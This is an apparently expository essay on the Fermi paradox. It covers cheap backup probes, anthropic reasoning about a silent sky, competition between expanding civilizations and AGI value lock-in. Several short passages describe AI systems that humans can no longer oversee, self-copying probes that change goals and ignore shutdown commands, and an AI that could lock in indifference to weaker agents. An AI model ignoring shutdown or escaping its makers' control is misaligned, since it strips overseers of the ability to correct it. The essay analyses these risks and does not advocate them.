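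An AI adviser that dismisses conquest as vanity is reassuring for weaker agents abroad, but its effect at home is less clear. Ivliev traces part of this idea to Rudolf Albrecht, who warned in 1988 that humans might become passengers in the systems they built to explore space. People who can no longer follow the decisions made on their behalf depend entirely on how the AI weighs their interests, even if it never sends out a ship.

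### The case for a cheap backup

Ivliev agrees with Popov that a rational AI would have no use for empires, but disagrees that it would stay at home. He considers a civilization whose AI can run and extend its industry in space without constant help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. Such a civilization could use few resources to insure itself against disaster by sending small probes to other stars. The probes might carry scientific records, genomes or embryos, along with the means to build more equipment on arrival.

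Let V be the value the civilization places on surviving and preserving its knowledge, p the chance per billion years that a disaster would destroy it if it had no backups, and c the cost of making them. Backups are rational if

pV > c.

Ivliev puts c close to zero. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 0.01c, one hundredth of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of

½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules.

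The kinetic energy of one probe would equal a little over two seconds of humanity's present energy use. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light-years, and the probes' combined kinetic energy would equal about six hours of that use. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

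These figures leave out the energy that the launch system wastes and whatever the probe needs for braking. A working factory may also weigh much more than 10 kilograms. At 10,000 tonnes, a probe's kinetic energy would equal about 26 days of humanity's energy use. That is a lot for us but trivial for a civilization that uses even a small part of its star's light.

Energy may not be the largest part of c, however. A distant backup could malfunction, or grow into a rival with different goals. If a civilization fears this enough, c is no longer close to zero. Ivliev answers that the probes would copy themselves only a limited number of times, with regular checks, and that their makers could shut them down. But a shutdown command takes 100 years to reach a probe 100 light-years away, and a probe that has changed its goals may ignore it. The inequality also assumes that backups work. If they have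 only a 10% chance of saving what the civilization values, the left side shrinks to a tenth.

Even so, Ivliev's argument makes it hard to believe that every civilization would refuse to make backups. A single old civilization that found them worthwhile could have seeded a large part of the Galaxy, even if all the others preferred to compute at home. A civilization would reject backups on principle only if it saw no risk of local disaster or placed no value on its long-term future.

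Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be quiet. Backups need little power and can stay dormant most of the time, so their makers have no reason to enclose stars or dismantle planets. He also expects the makers to protect worlds that have life. The probes could observe a biosphere from a distance, take their materials from airless bodies, and release living things only where nothing already lives.

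The inequality doesn't imply that a civilization would protect living worlds, though. A civilization that cares only about its own survival has reason to make backups, but no reason to spare someone else's planet if it is the best place to put one. It might even consider young civilizations one of the dangers that make backups necessary. At 0.1c, the same 10-kilogram probe would hit a planet with the energy of about a million tons of TNT. If backups take few resources to make, so do weapons, and a civilization that had placed machines near its neighbors could use them for either purpose.

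Ivliev thinks the best explanation for the silence is that no old, stable civilization with this kind of industry ever arose close enough to reach us. If even one had, its probes should be in the Solar System or nearby, and nobody has found any. He also considers that the probes are too sparse, that we can't yet detect them, or that every civilization has some reason not to send them. He prefers his first explanation because it doesn't require many independent civilizations to cooperate, hide or hold back. Tomaswick, however, partly reads the paper as implying that quiet probes surround us.

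Ivliev argues that the probes would be small, inactive and hard to notice, but then treats our failure to notice any as evidence that they aren't here. That evidence is weak until someone has searched the places where such a probe could remain for billions of years. For now, his argument supports the claim that powerful civilizations would not all stay at home better than it supports the claim that none has come here.

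## What survivors can infer from a silent sky

If Ivliev is right that no old civilization ever arose close enough to reach us, we have had no chance to observe how one treats weaker agents. So before we infer anything about that treatment from the silence, we need to know how likely we were to find ourselves alone.

### How surprising is an empty Galaxy?

Estimates of the number of civilizations usually start from the Drake equation, named after the radio astronomer Frank Drake. It multiplies seven factors to get the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy: the number of stars that form each year, the fraction that have planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

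Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from the usual practice of putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, as if every guess were certain. Their example has nine made-up factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that guess were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But several factors could easily be small at once. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

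The real equation has a much larger uncertainty, which is how often life begins. The first living thing may have needed a long molecule to come together by chance, and the odds of that fall exponentially with the molecule's length. A small uncertainty about the length therefore makes the odds uncertain by many powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues set an optimistic median of one origin of life per habitable planet, but gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That leaves about a 16% chance that life starts on fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ habitable planets.

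With their ranges for the other factors, the average number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This result comes largely from the 50 powers of ten. But Sandberg and colleagues also picked a published estimate for each factor at random and multiplied those. Although most of the published totals are optimistic, the recombined estimates still gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

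None of these figures accounts for the silence. How much the silence raises the 52% and 38% depends on what we think it rules out.

| What we take the silence to show | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| None of 1,000 sampled stars has a civilization | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization exists within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization uses most of the starlight in any of 100,000 surveyed galaxies | 66% | 54% |
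| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on the assumption that civilizations able to settle the Galaxy would have done so, and openly enough for us to notice. Suppose there is an even chance that this is wrong, because settlers would hide or leave living worlds alone. Sandberg and colleagues' formula for such systematic failures then lowers the figures in that row to about 67% and 53%. We therefore can't use the 99.6% to argue that there is no conduct to explain, because the figure is that high only if we already know how settlers behave.

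Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how much the silence should change our estimates of different factors. The most uncertain one, the fraction of planets with life, changes most. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the row of the table, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of 2 at most. In their view, the silence is very weak evidence that civilizations die young or that interstellar travel is impossible. Similarly, someone this unsure about the origin of life has little reason to conclude from the silence that powerful agents are shy, peaceful or murderous.

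Other starting assumptions also make an empty universe plausible. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) assumed even less about biology and found about an 18% chance that aliens exist within the observable universe. Different assumptions gave figures between 1.4% and 47%. Lacki concluded that we are probably isolated but shouldn't be confident of it.

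### Only survivors look at the sky

Even if civilizations are common, the silence is hard to interpret as evidence of how the strong treat the weak, because civilizations destroyed by expanders aren't around to observe it. Judging expanders by what survivors see is like estimating a battle's losses by counting the soldiers who return, without knowing how many were sent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters how we correct for this. A "site" is a planet where a civilization like ours will arise unless somebody prevents it. Civilizations are either rare or abundant, and powerful ones practice either displacement or restraint. The four combinations are initially equally likely, so displacement starts with a 50% chance.

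If civilizations are rare, none is close enough to affect another, so the inhabitants of every site survive and see a silent sky. If civilizations are abundant, there are 1,000 times as many sites. Displacers leave 1% of these untouched, and everyone there sees a silent sky. Restrainers leave all of them untouched, but at half of them the inhabitants notice signs of other civilizations, such as large structures around other stars.

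We can weigh these cases in at least three ways. First, we could ask how likely a fixed site, such as the Earth, was to survive and see silence. Second, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in our reference class. If that class is civilizations at our stage, we should ask what share of them see silence. Third, the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, so we should ask how many civilizations at our stage see silence.

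| Invented case | Fixed site: chance of surviving and seeing silence | SSA: share of existing observers who see silence | SIA: number of observers who see silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, displacement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare, restraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abundant, displacement | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| Abundant, restraint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 |
| **Chance of displacement** | 1.01 / 2.51 = **40%** | 2 / 3.5 = **57%** | 11 / 512 = **2%** |

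The bottom row is the total for the two displacement cases divided by the total for all four. The sky and the civilizations are the same in every column, so the results differ only because of the method of reasoning. Someone using SSA should think displacement slightly more likely than before, while someone using SIA should almost rule it out.

The methods give different results partly because they treat lost sites differently. Under SSA, the loss of 99% of the sites doesn't count against displacement, because everyone who remains sees what we see. If we learned that civilizations were abundant, SSA would give displacement a 67% chance (1/1.5). Judging by a fixed site would give it 2% (0.01/0.51), and so would SIA (10/510), because the factor of 1,000 applies to both abundant cases and cancels.

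The two methods also disagree about how common civilizations are. Under SIA, they are 99.6% likely to be abundant, since 510 of the 512 observers live in an abundant universe. Judging by a fixed site gives an 80% chance that they are rare, in which case the silence isn't evidence of how they behave. This is why the overall answers differ so much, even though the methods agree about what abundant civilizations would be like.

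### Counting observers

Sandberg and colleagues drew no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Lukas Finnveden, in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), worked out how the answer changes under the self-indication assumption (SIA). The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one civilization arises per 10¹⁰ stars, there should be about a trillion, and at least one would almost certainly have colonized the Milky Way by now. Finnveden therefore rules out that rate. If one arises per 10²⁰ stars, there should be about 100, and it wouldn't be very surprising that we haven't seen any.

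If one civilization arises per 10³⁰ stars, we are almost certainly alone in the observable universe. But the whole universe may be far larger, and a large enough region would contain civilizations like ours whether the rate is one per 10³⁰ stars or one per 10²⁰. It would contain 10 billion times as many at the higher rate, so if the two rates seemed equally likely at first, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the higher one 10 billion times as likely. Finnveden concludes that anyone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that we will meet other civilizations if we leave the Galaxy.

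*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies similar reasoning to the idea that life spreads from one planetary system to another. Universes where this is possible would have a billion times more civilizations, so under SIA we probably live in one. Our Galaxy should then have many planets with life, which makes the silence even harder to explain.

Olson made the calculation precise for expanding civilizations in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. Let α be the rate at which they appear, v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s a constant for the space and time in which they could have appeared. The fraction of the universe they have not reached is exp(−αv³s). Whatever makes expanders common should also make civilizations at our stage common, but these can arise only in untouched space. Their number is therefore proportional to

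α × exp(−αv³s).

Olson starts by treating every power of ten for α as equally likely, which means a probability density proportional to 1/α. Multiplying this by the number of civilizations cancels the α in front and leaves exp(−αv³s), so α has an average value of 1/(v³s). For us to see an expander, its light must have reached us but its frontier must not. The expected number of these is α(1 − v³)s. With the average value of α, this becomes

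1/v³ − 1,

and the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³. If expanders travel at half the speed of light, we should expect seven in view and have an 88% chance of at least one. At 90% of the speed of light, the chance is 27%. "Visible" here means only that the light has arrived, since astronomers would still have to recognize what they were looking at.

Kipping applies SIA to the infection model in much the same way. The filled fraction of the universe is 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which infections start and k stands for everything else in the model. The number of observers in the remaining space is proportional to λ × exp(−kλ), which is greatest when kλ = 1 and the filled fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If λ were ten times higher than this, there would be about 1/800 as many observers, because almost no space would be left for them, and if it were ten times lower, there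 would be about a quarter as many, because few would arise.

To predict how full the universe is, we need a prior over λ as well as this peak at 63%. If we follow Olson and treat every power of ten in λ as equally likely, every filled fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. There is then a 50% chance that more than half the universe is full, and only a 1% chance that more than 99% of it is. A half-full universe is therefore much less of a coincidence under SIA than it would otherwise be.

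Kipping thinks the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives some support to the existence of infections. Without infections, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, and we don't see one. Infections could explain this by suppressing observers, but Kipping adds that they are only one candidate. The universe may instead be full of observers who are hard to see.

### Agents that leave room for others

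Vinding's anthropic argument for quiet expansionists builds on that possibility. In the formulas above, the exponential accounts for observers who never arise because expanders got there first. Quiet expansionists let civilizations like ours arise in their territory, so that loss disappears and the number of observers keeps growing with the number of civilizations. Finnveden could rule out a trillion civilizations only by assuming that at least one would have colonized the Galaxy in a way we would notice. If they all hid and spared places like the Earth, a trillion would be consistent with the silent sky, and SIA would strongly favor that many.

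Vinding concludes that SIA favors a high proportion of quiet expansionists relative to visible ones, and that it also favors quiet expansionists, plausibly by orders of magnitude, over the view that civilizations are too rare ever to meet. He also argues from SSA that in a universe with both kinds of expander, most observers at our stage would live in quiet territory, so we should suspect that we do too. He cautions that anthropic arguments are notoriously hard to assess, and that his mainly compares a few simple models and leaves out others, such as one in which large-scale colonization is impossible.

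That omission matters for inferring conduct, because civilizations that never leave home or die young also leave every site untouched. In the invented example, replacing "restraint" with "non-expansion" would change none of the numbers. SIA favors whichever hypothesis puts the most observers in our position, and it can't distinguish a powerful agent that spared us from one that never came. To prefer restraint, we would need some other reason to think that powerful agents expand and then hold back.

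Work on humanity's own prospects has the same limitation. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) considered the chance q that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand across the universe. Under SIA, we should divide our starting probability for each value of q by q and then rescale, because a lower q leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who started out thinking q = 0.5 and q = 0.005 equally likely would end up 99% sure of the lower value.

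Olson and Ord show that this shift applies equally to every independent obstacle between our stage and expansion. We should therefore become more pessimistic about surviving and also think it less likely that survivors choose to expand. SIA thus suggests that few civilizations expand, but we can't infer from it whether the others are dead, contented or confined by someone stronger. Even a perfect survey that found no expanders would leave the estimate of q unchanged. The shift would reverse only if we succeeded in expanding ourselves, and by then it would be too late to help us plan for expansion.

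The main reason to distrust SIA is how strongly it favors theories with more observers. In a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. In Olson's version, the philosopher keeps betting on that theory and goes into debt as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

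Olson's results don't favor ever more life, because too many expanders would have left no room for us. But they narrow α to a range of about three orders of magnitude however uncertain we were at first, and Olson calls the use of SIA the weakest link in the argument. Relying on SIA is a bigger problem for Vinding's argument, because quiet expansionists don't take up the room that observers need. If SIA can outweigh almost any initial doubt, it can also make a very implausible form of hiding look likely.

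### Which observers count?

SSA avoids that result but may let us infer very little. As Kipping points out, everyone who lives in one of the last gaps of a nearly full universe finds their own region untouched. If we consider only that we exist in an untouched region, we can't use SSA to tell whether the universe is nearly full or nearly empty.

We can learn more under SSA by adding other facts, such as our early date, but then the result depends heavily on the details. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook ran a version of the model with eight uncertain quantities under both rules. Given that we see no grabby civilizations, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% under SIA and about 85% under SSA. The SSA figure ranges from 64% to 92% with more optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about how hard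 it is for life to evolve, so the answer depends mostly on which rule we use.

SSA favors universes in which our date is typical. Our date would be typical if grabby civilizations set a deadline, or if planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, since few civilizations would then arise much later even without the deadline. Cook's SSA calculation mostly favors the second explanation, which doesn't need expanders.

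Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues reached the opposite result by switching reference classes. They argued that there were many hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argued that we are early by comparing us with all civilizations, including those on much longer-lived planets. If we compare ourselves with all civilizations in both arguments, the date we appeared favors either few hard steps or a short limit on how long planets stay habitable. In both cases we look less early, so there is less for grabby civilizations to explain.

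Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, raises a different problem with the reference class. If grabby civilizations fill the universe with their own people, those people should vastly outnumber observers on planets like ours. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should then expect to belong to a grabby civilization. So the hypothesis may explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history, but not why we aren't grabby aliens.

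If we left grabby aliens out of the reference class because we know we aren't grabby, we could also leave out everyone who lives around a long-lived star, because we know we don't. That would remove the puzzle of why we appear so early in the universe's history. Barta also considers that expanders might have very few observers of their own, either because they are machines that build without anyone living among them or because they are unconscious artificial intelligences. Barta finds these options unappealing, but they show that what we infer about expanders' conduct can depend on whether they have minds.

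To add Barta's point to the invented example, suppose that in both abundant cases the expanders have a million inhabitants for every observer at our stage. The share of all observers who see what we see then falls to about one in a million under displacement and half that under restraint. Almost all the probability moves to the two rare cases, and the probability of displacement returns to 50%. We would conclude that expanders are rare and learn nothing about how they would behave. When Cook included the observers that grabby civilizations create, the chance that we are alone rose only from 85% to 89%, because it was already so high.

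SSA also has odd consequences. Olson notes that evidence of an early universe hostile to life can raise the estimated chance of seeing expanders today. If nobody could have arisen long before us, our arrival time is typical only if something will soon stop others from arising, as expanders would.

Cook prefers to set these probabilities aside and ask how we should act. If civilizations are common, more people in our exact position are making the same choice, so the choice has larger effects overall. Cook finds that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should act as if we will meet other grabby civilizations, while someone who cares about average well-being should act as if we probably won't, unless trade with them would be very profitable. This approach avoids the dispute between SSA and SIA, but its answer depends on what we value, which is no easier to settle.

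### What would make the method matter less

Learning how common life is would help most. If we found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, we would know without relying on SIA that origins of life are common. The later steps to civilization might still be hard, but if we established that civilizations were abundant too, SIA and the fixed-site method would agree. In the invented example, both would give displacement a probability of 2%, although SSA would still give it 67%. If we learned instead that civilizations were rare, all three methods would give 50%, and we would know that the silence was not evidence about conduct. In his website summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which has the same title as the paper, Sandberg stresses that even a little more information can change our beliefs.

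Evidence about long-lived stars would mainly affect conclusions drawn with SSA. If we were certain that their planets could support advanced life, we couldn't explain our early date by assuming they can't, and Cook finds that SSA would then favor grabby civilizations in our future. In one set of runs that assumed some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell to 59%, or to 40% if we count only the fact that nobody has taken over our region. But we would have to be very sure, because when he started with only a 0.3% chance that planets stop being habitable within 10 billion years, updating with SSA raised that to 55%. The chance that we are alone was then still about 58%.

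We may also be able to test SIA. Olson and Ord found that it shifts our estimate of the fastest practical travel speed even more than our estimate of q, because we have to divide by v³. Someone undecided between 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the lower speed, since slow expanders leave room for far more civilizations like ours. If engineers found that much faster travel was practical, something would be wrong with SIA or the model of expansion, and we could discard the gloomy estimate of q. But if a survey certain to detect every visible expander found none, that would completely cancel the shift in the speed estimate. The test therefore depends on how much of the sky astronomers have effectively searched, a question that Olson and Ord leave open.

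The inference also depends on how often restraint would go unnoticed. The invented example assumed that half of the protected civilizations would see a silent sky. If only one in 1,000 did, because restrained agents still build large works elsewhere, the chance of displacement would rise to 50% for a fixed site, 67% under SSA and 85% under SIA. The methods would still give different results, but none would make restraint more likely than displacement.

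The example also assumed that restrained agents can protect every site in their territory. Suppose instead that less scrupulous rivals take 99% of the sites, and that half of the remaining civilizations still see a silent sky. The abundant restraint case would then contain 5 observers like us instead of 500, and the chance of displacement under SIA would rise from 2% to 65%, if we count the rivals' conquests as part of the restraint case.

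## Whether restraint survives competition

Whether less scrupulous rivals would take most of the sites depends on how much an agent loses by showing restraint. An agent that leaves inhabited systems alone gives up some fuel and some places to build, and checking for inhabitants before it lands takes time. If those losses let others get ahead, restrained agents could start out common and still end up with very little.

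### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives the classic argument that restraint would not survive competition. In its model, colonists send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Each seed that lands grows into a colony, which eventually launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony can act on its own values, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to make up the frontier.

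The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. If G is above 1 at the frontier, a branch can trade some of its growth for speed by launching sooner or flying farther between stops. As long as its G stays at 1 or more, the branch survives and pulls ahead.

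Suppose a colony doubles its resources every 10 years, and after 200 years it can launch enough seeds for ten to survive. The seeds travel 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, so the frontier advances 10 light-years every 220 years. A branch that launches only enough seeds for one to survive needs a tenth of the resources, so it can launch 33 years earlier, and its frontier moves 18% faster.

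Colonists at the frontier have to put nearly all of an oasis's resources into sending out seeds, because those who use the oasis for something else, or leave it to its inhabitants, fall behind. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to found a new colony. Nearly all of those resources therefore go to seeds that die on the way.

In the model, colonists who fall behind hurry after the frontier and skip oases where they would grow too slowly. They leave behind large, quiet regions full of unused resources, with a few lone oases like ours. A weak civilization could therefore survive because colonists skipped its system. In a 1998 exchange titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai suggested that regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last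 long, but thought a wave of colonists might have passed through here and moved on. If so, we might find its debris, and the resources best suited to fast growth should be scarcer than we would expect from natural processes.

Hanson's model shows which behavior wins at the frontier, but he doesn't estimate what share of all resources such a race would use. The winners might consume most of a galaxy or only a tiny part of it.

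### Which values spread best

*What values will control the Future?* (Buhler 2023) generalizes Hanson's idea as the "Grabby Values Selection Thesis". Values that lead to more expansion should, all else equal, be more common among the civilizations that control the most space. Buhler considers this trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. It should be much stronger among the members of one civilization than between civilizations, unless the civilization fixes its values early. Concern for others could be a handicap, because those who worry about causing suffering will spend time and resources avoiding it, while those who don't can start expanding at once.

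Buhler similarly objected that Vinding's quiet expansionists might expand more slowly than grabby civilizations. A civilization that hides can't openly capture most of a star's energy, so it may have less energy for ships. Vinding replied that both kinds might reach the highest speed physics allows, and that loud civilizations might even be slower because they would divert resources to huge structures, whose energy would be hard to send to scouts already far ahead. Buhler agreed that selection would be much weaker if everyone could reach top speed without using all their resources.

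Vinding's reply works well near the speed of light and poorly far below it. At low speeds, halving a ship's kinetic energy reduces its speed by 29%. At 0.999c, halving the kinetic energy reduces the speed by only 0.3%, to 0.996c.

A civilization can also spend its extra resources on more ships instead of faster ones. Suppose two civilizations each own half of one galaxy and will divide a second galaxy in proportion to what each spends on the contest. If both value what they keep as much as what they gain, each does best by spending half of its resources. If one cares only about gaining, it spends everything. The other then does best by spending about 41% and gets only 29% of the new galaxy. Valuing resources for something other than conquest can therefore be a disadvantage even if everyone travels at the same speed.

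Sparing life need not mean leaving many resources unused, however. If explorers leave one star in 10,000 alone, the typical distance between the remaining stars increases by only about 0.003%. If they leave half alone, it increases by 26%. Protecting rare inhabited systems should therefore hinder expansion very little, while leaving nearly everything unused could hinder it a lot.

### What a 1% handicap costs

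Suppose that restraint costs 1% of speed. Two civilizations arise separately, start expanding at the same time, and stop where they meet, as in the model of Hanson and colleagues. If one travels at speed v and the other at 0.99v, the faster one's share of the line between their homes is

v / (v + 0.99v) = 1/1.99 = 50.25%.

If two civilizations start expanding at the same time and the restrained one is 1% slower, it still gets 49.75% of the distance between their homes, so it loses little. The faster one could try to go around, but beyond the slower one's home, the slower one stays ahead for 99 times the distance between their homes. If they started a billion light-years apart, that is 99 billion light-years, and the accelerating expansion of the universe has already put galaxies that far away out of reach.

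The result is very different if the two are branches of one civilization and start from the same star. The faster branch reaches a site at distance d after a time d/v, and the slower one after d/(0.99v). At half the speed of light, the faster branch is only about ten weeks ahead after 10 light-years, and a minor delay could cancel its lead. After 100,000 light-years it is about 2,000 years ahead. If the first to arrive can keep the site, the restrained branch eventually loses the whole frontier and keeps only the sites it held nearer home.

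Whether restraint survives also depends on how many stops settlers make. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops, which give selection many generations to act on, with long-range settlement, which needs few. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, and a faster variant could appear in any of them. If the first ships fly directly to most of their destinations, a faster variant may have little time to appear.

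Restraint can survive competition between civilizations fairly easily, but it survives within a civilization only if all its branches follow the same policy. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) similarly expected the mix of ruthless and careful colonists to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

Such coordination would be hard. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* points out that colonies are too far away to ask for approval before every decision, and that a single colony that breaks away and keeps expanding could undo the success of restraining all the others. Suppose a civilization has 100 billion colonies, each with the same independent chance of breaking away. For at least an even chance that none ever does, each colony's chance must be no more than about 7 in a trillion.

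### Racing first and being kind later

A kind civilization might avoid a competitive disadvantage by copying its ruthless rivals' strategies. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the general idea that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, humans can use a similar one. If so, humans who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

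In space, a kind civilization would compete for resources as hard as any other, then put them to better use once the expansion was over. Its probes would need to carry only some extra instructions. If those slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival's probe after traveling 10 billion light-years.

This works for lifeless matter, but it doesn't help anyone living in the probes' path. If the ruthless strategy is to dismantle inhabited systems for fuel, a civilization that copies it will kill the inhabitants and can't bring them back later. To spare them, it has to accept whatever disadvantage comes with leaving their systems alone.

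Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) gives moral constraints of this kind as one of several reasons the assumption might fail. Carlsmith worries most about "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Two rivals that want resources for some further purpose could both gain by agreeing to avoid this waste, but a locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn the resources.

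Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing locusts from arising or becoming powerful, but he fears the control this would take could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Such control could also endanger weaker civilizations, because a protector that can't tell which young civilization will produce locusts might hold all of them back.

How much protection is necessary depends on whether attack or defense is easier. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that whoever reaches a region first can defend it with few resources, because an attacker has to send its forces so far. But the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge incoming weapons, and would then take a lot of resources to protect. Easy defense would help any civilization keep what it holds, whether that is a restrained civilization's reserves or what a ruthless one has taken.

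### Do all minds end up kind or exploitative?

The forum post about "good" and "evil" explorers makes a broader conjecture that any collection of minds eventually settles into either respecting or disrespecting weaker minds. It also applies this idea to AI. An AI would be misaligned if it treated humanity the way an evil explorer treats a primitive species, but might not be if it treated humanity the way a good explorer would.

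One commenter objected that explorers could adopt an intermediate policy and protect only systems with complex life. Another thought the evil explorers' extra resources would give them a decisive advantage, especially if they could destroy young civilizations from a distance. Good explorers, in this commenter's view, would foresee this and become more aggressive themselves, perhaps dismantling every uninhabited planet to build defenses. The first evil explorer would win if attack were much easier than defense, but otherwise each civilization would hold its own region. The commenter also expected very intelligent rivals to predict the outcome of a war and negotiate instead of fighting.

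These objections seriously weaken the conjecture. Good and evil explorers who can each defend their own territory could coexist indefinitely, and the 1% example shows that a small difference in speed wouldn't necessarily end that. Explorers who dismantle everything except inhabited planets fit neither category. The conjecture is more plausible for branches of one civilization that compete for the same sites, but that competition favors the faster branches, which may well be the exploiters.

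*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes a pressure toward restraint. If evolution favors cooperation and each additional resource is worth less than the last, old societies may have little reason to keep taking more. Diminishing returns could protect weaker agents, since a civilization with a million stars may gain little from one more. The pressure to cooperate is less reassuring, because cooperation is most useful with partners who can reciprocate. Carlsmith likewise thinks locusts might benefit from being nice to one another, but doubts that this would extend to the weak.

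### An AI that keeps its goals

Selection can favor ruthless branches only if the branches differ. If a single AI settled the Galaxy with copies that all had and kept the same goals, there would be no differences for selection to act on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make such stability possible. They think people could record complex values exactly and build institutions from AGIs that would competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

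Finnveden estimated how well such a record would last. If cosmic rays have a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each stored bit on any given day, each bit in a single copy would flip about five times over a billion years, and the record would be meaningless. If a computer kept three copies and corrected them every day by majority vote, an error would survive only when two copies of the same bit flipped on the same day. That would still leave about 2 million errors in a petabyte of data. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of containing no errors.

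This assumes that a functioning civilization keeps replacing the machines. It also applies only to the record of the goals, and an AI that keeps learning might interpret that record differently over time. The AI's goals might not be separate from the rest of what it learns. Distant copies might also diverge, as Walton expected, because signals between them take so long. Finnveden and colleagues also consider internal rebellion, natural disasters and alien civilizations as possible causes of the stability ending.

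*Until the Stars Burn Out* points out that even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of failure is k each year, the AI's goals stay stable for 1/k years on average. At one in a million per year, that is a million years, about the time a frontier moving at 0.1c needs to cross the Galaxy. The goals would have only a 37% chance of holding for the whole crossing. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, k would have to be below about 7 in 10 billion. The risk may fall as the AI learns to prevent failures, but it may also rise with the number of colonies, since any of them could start a faster branch.

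An AI that began with no concern for weaker agents could preserve its indifference just as well. Competition among its builders or during its training might also shape its goals before it launched anything. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of almost winner-takes-all races that determine who shapes a space-faring civilization. Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism* suggests that the members of a species who push it across interstellar space may be unusually ruthless or fanatical. But if an AI started out valuing weaker agents and kept its copies united, its remaining competitors would be civilizations that arose elsewhere, and it would lose very little territory to them from a 1% handicap.

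## What searches of the sky and the Solar System have found

An expander that uses its territory heavily should give off waste heat, whether or not it spares the living worlds inside. Astronomers have looked for that heat in whole galaxies and around single stars. They have searched far less of the Solar System for small machines, which may be the only trace a quiet expander leaves.

### Heat from whole galaxies

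The first large survey used WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared light. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in the third part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, examined about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the mid-infrared that they could be converting more than 50%, but dust is the more likely cause. Dust absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, much as a Dyson sphere would, and galaxies that form stars quickly have a lot of it.

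WISE would miss very cold structures. Curtis and colleagues describe Brian Lacki's search for galaxies enclosed so completely that they radiate at just above the temperature of the background radiation from the Big Bang. An engine gets the most work out of starlight when it releases its waste heat at that temperature. Lacki found no such galaxy in a catalog from the Planck satellite. The result covers roughly three million galaxies, but it rules out only complete enclosure.

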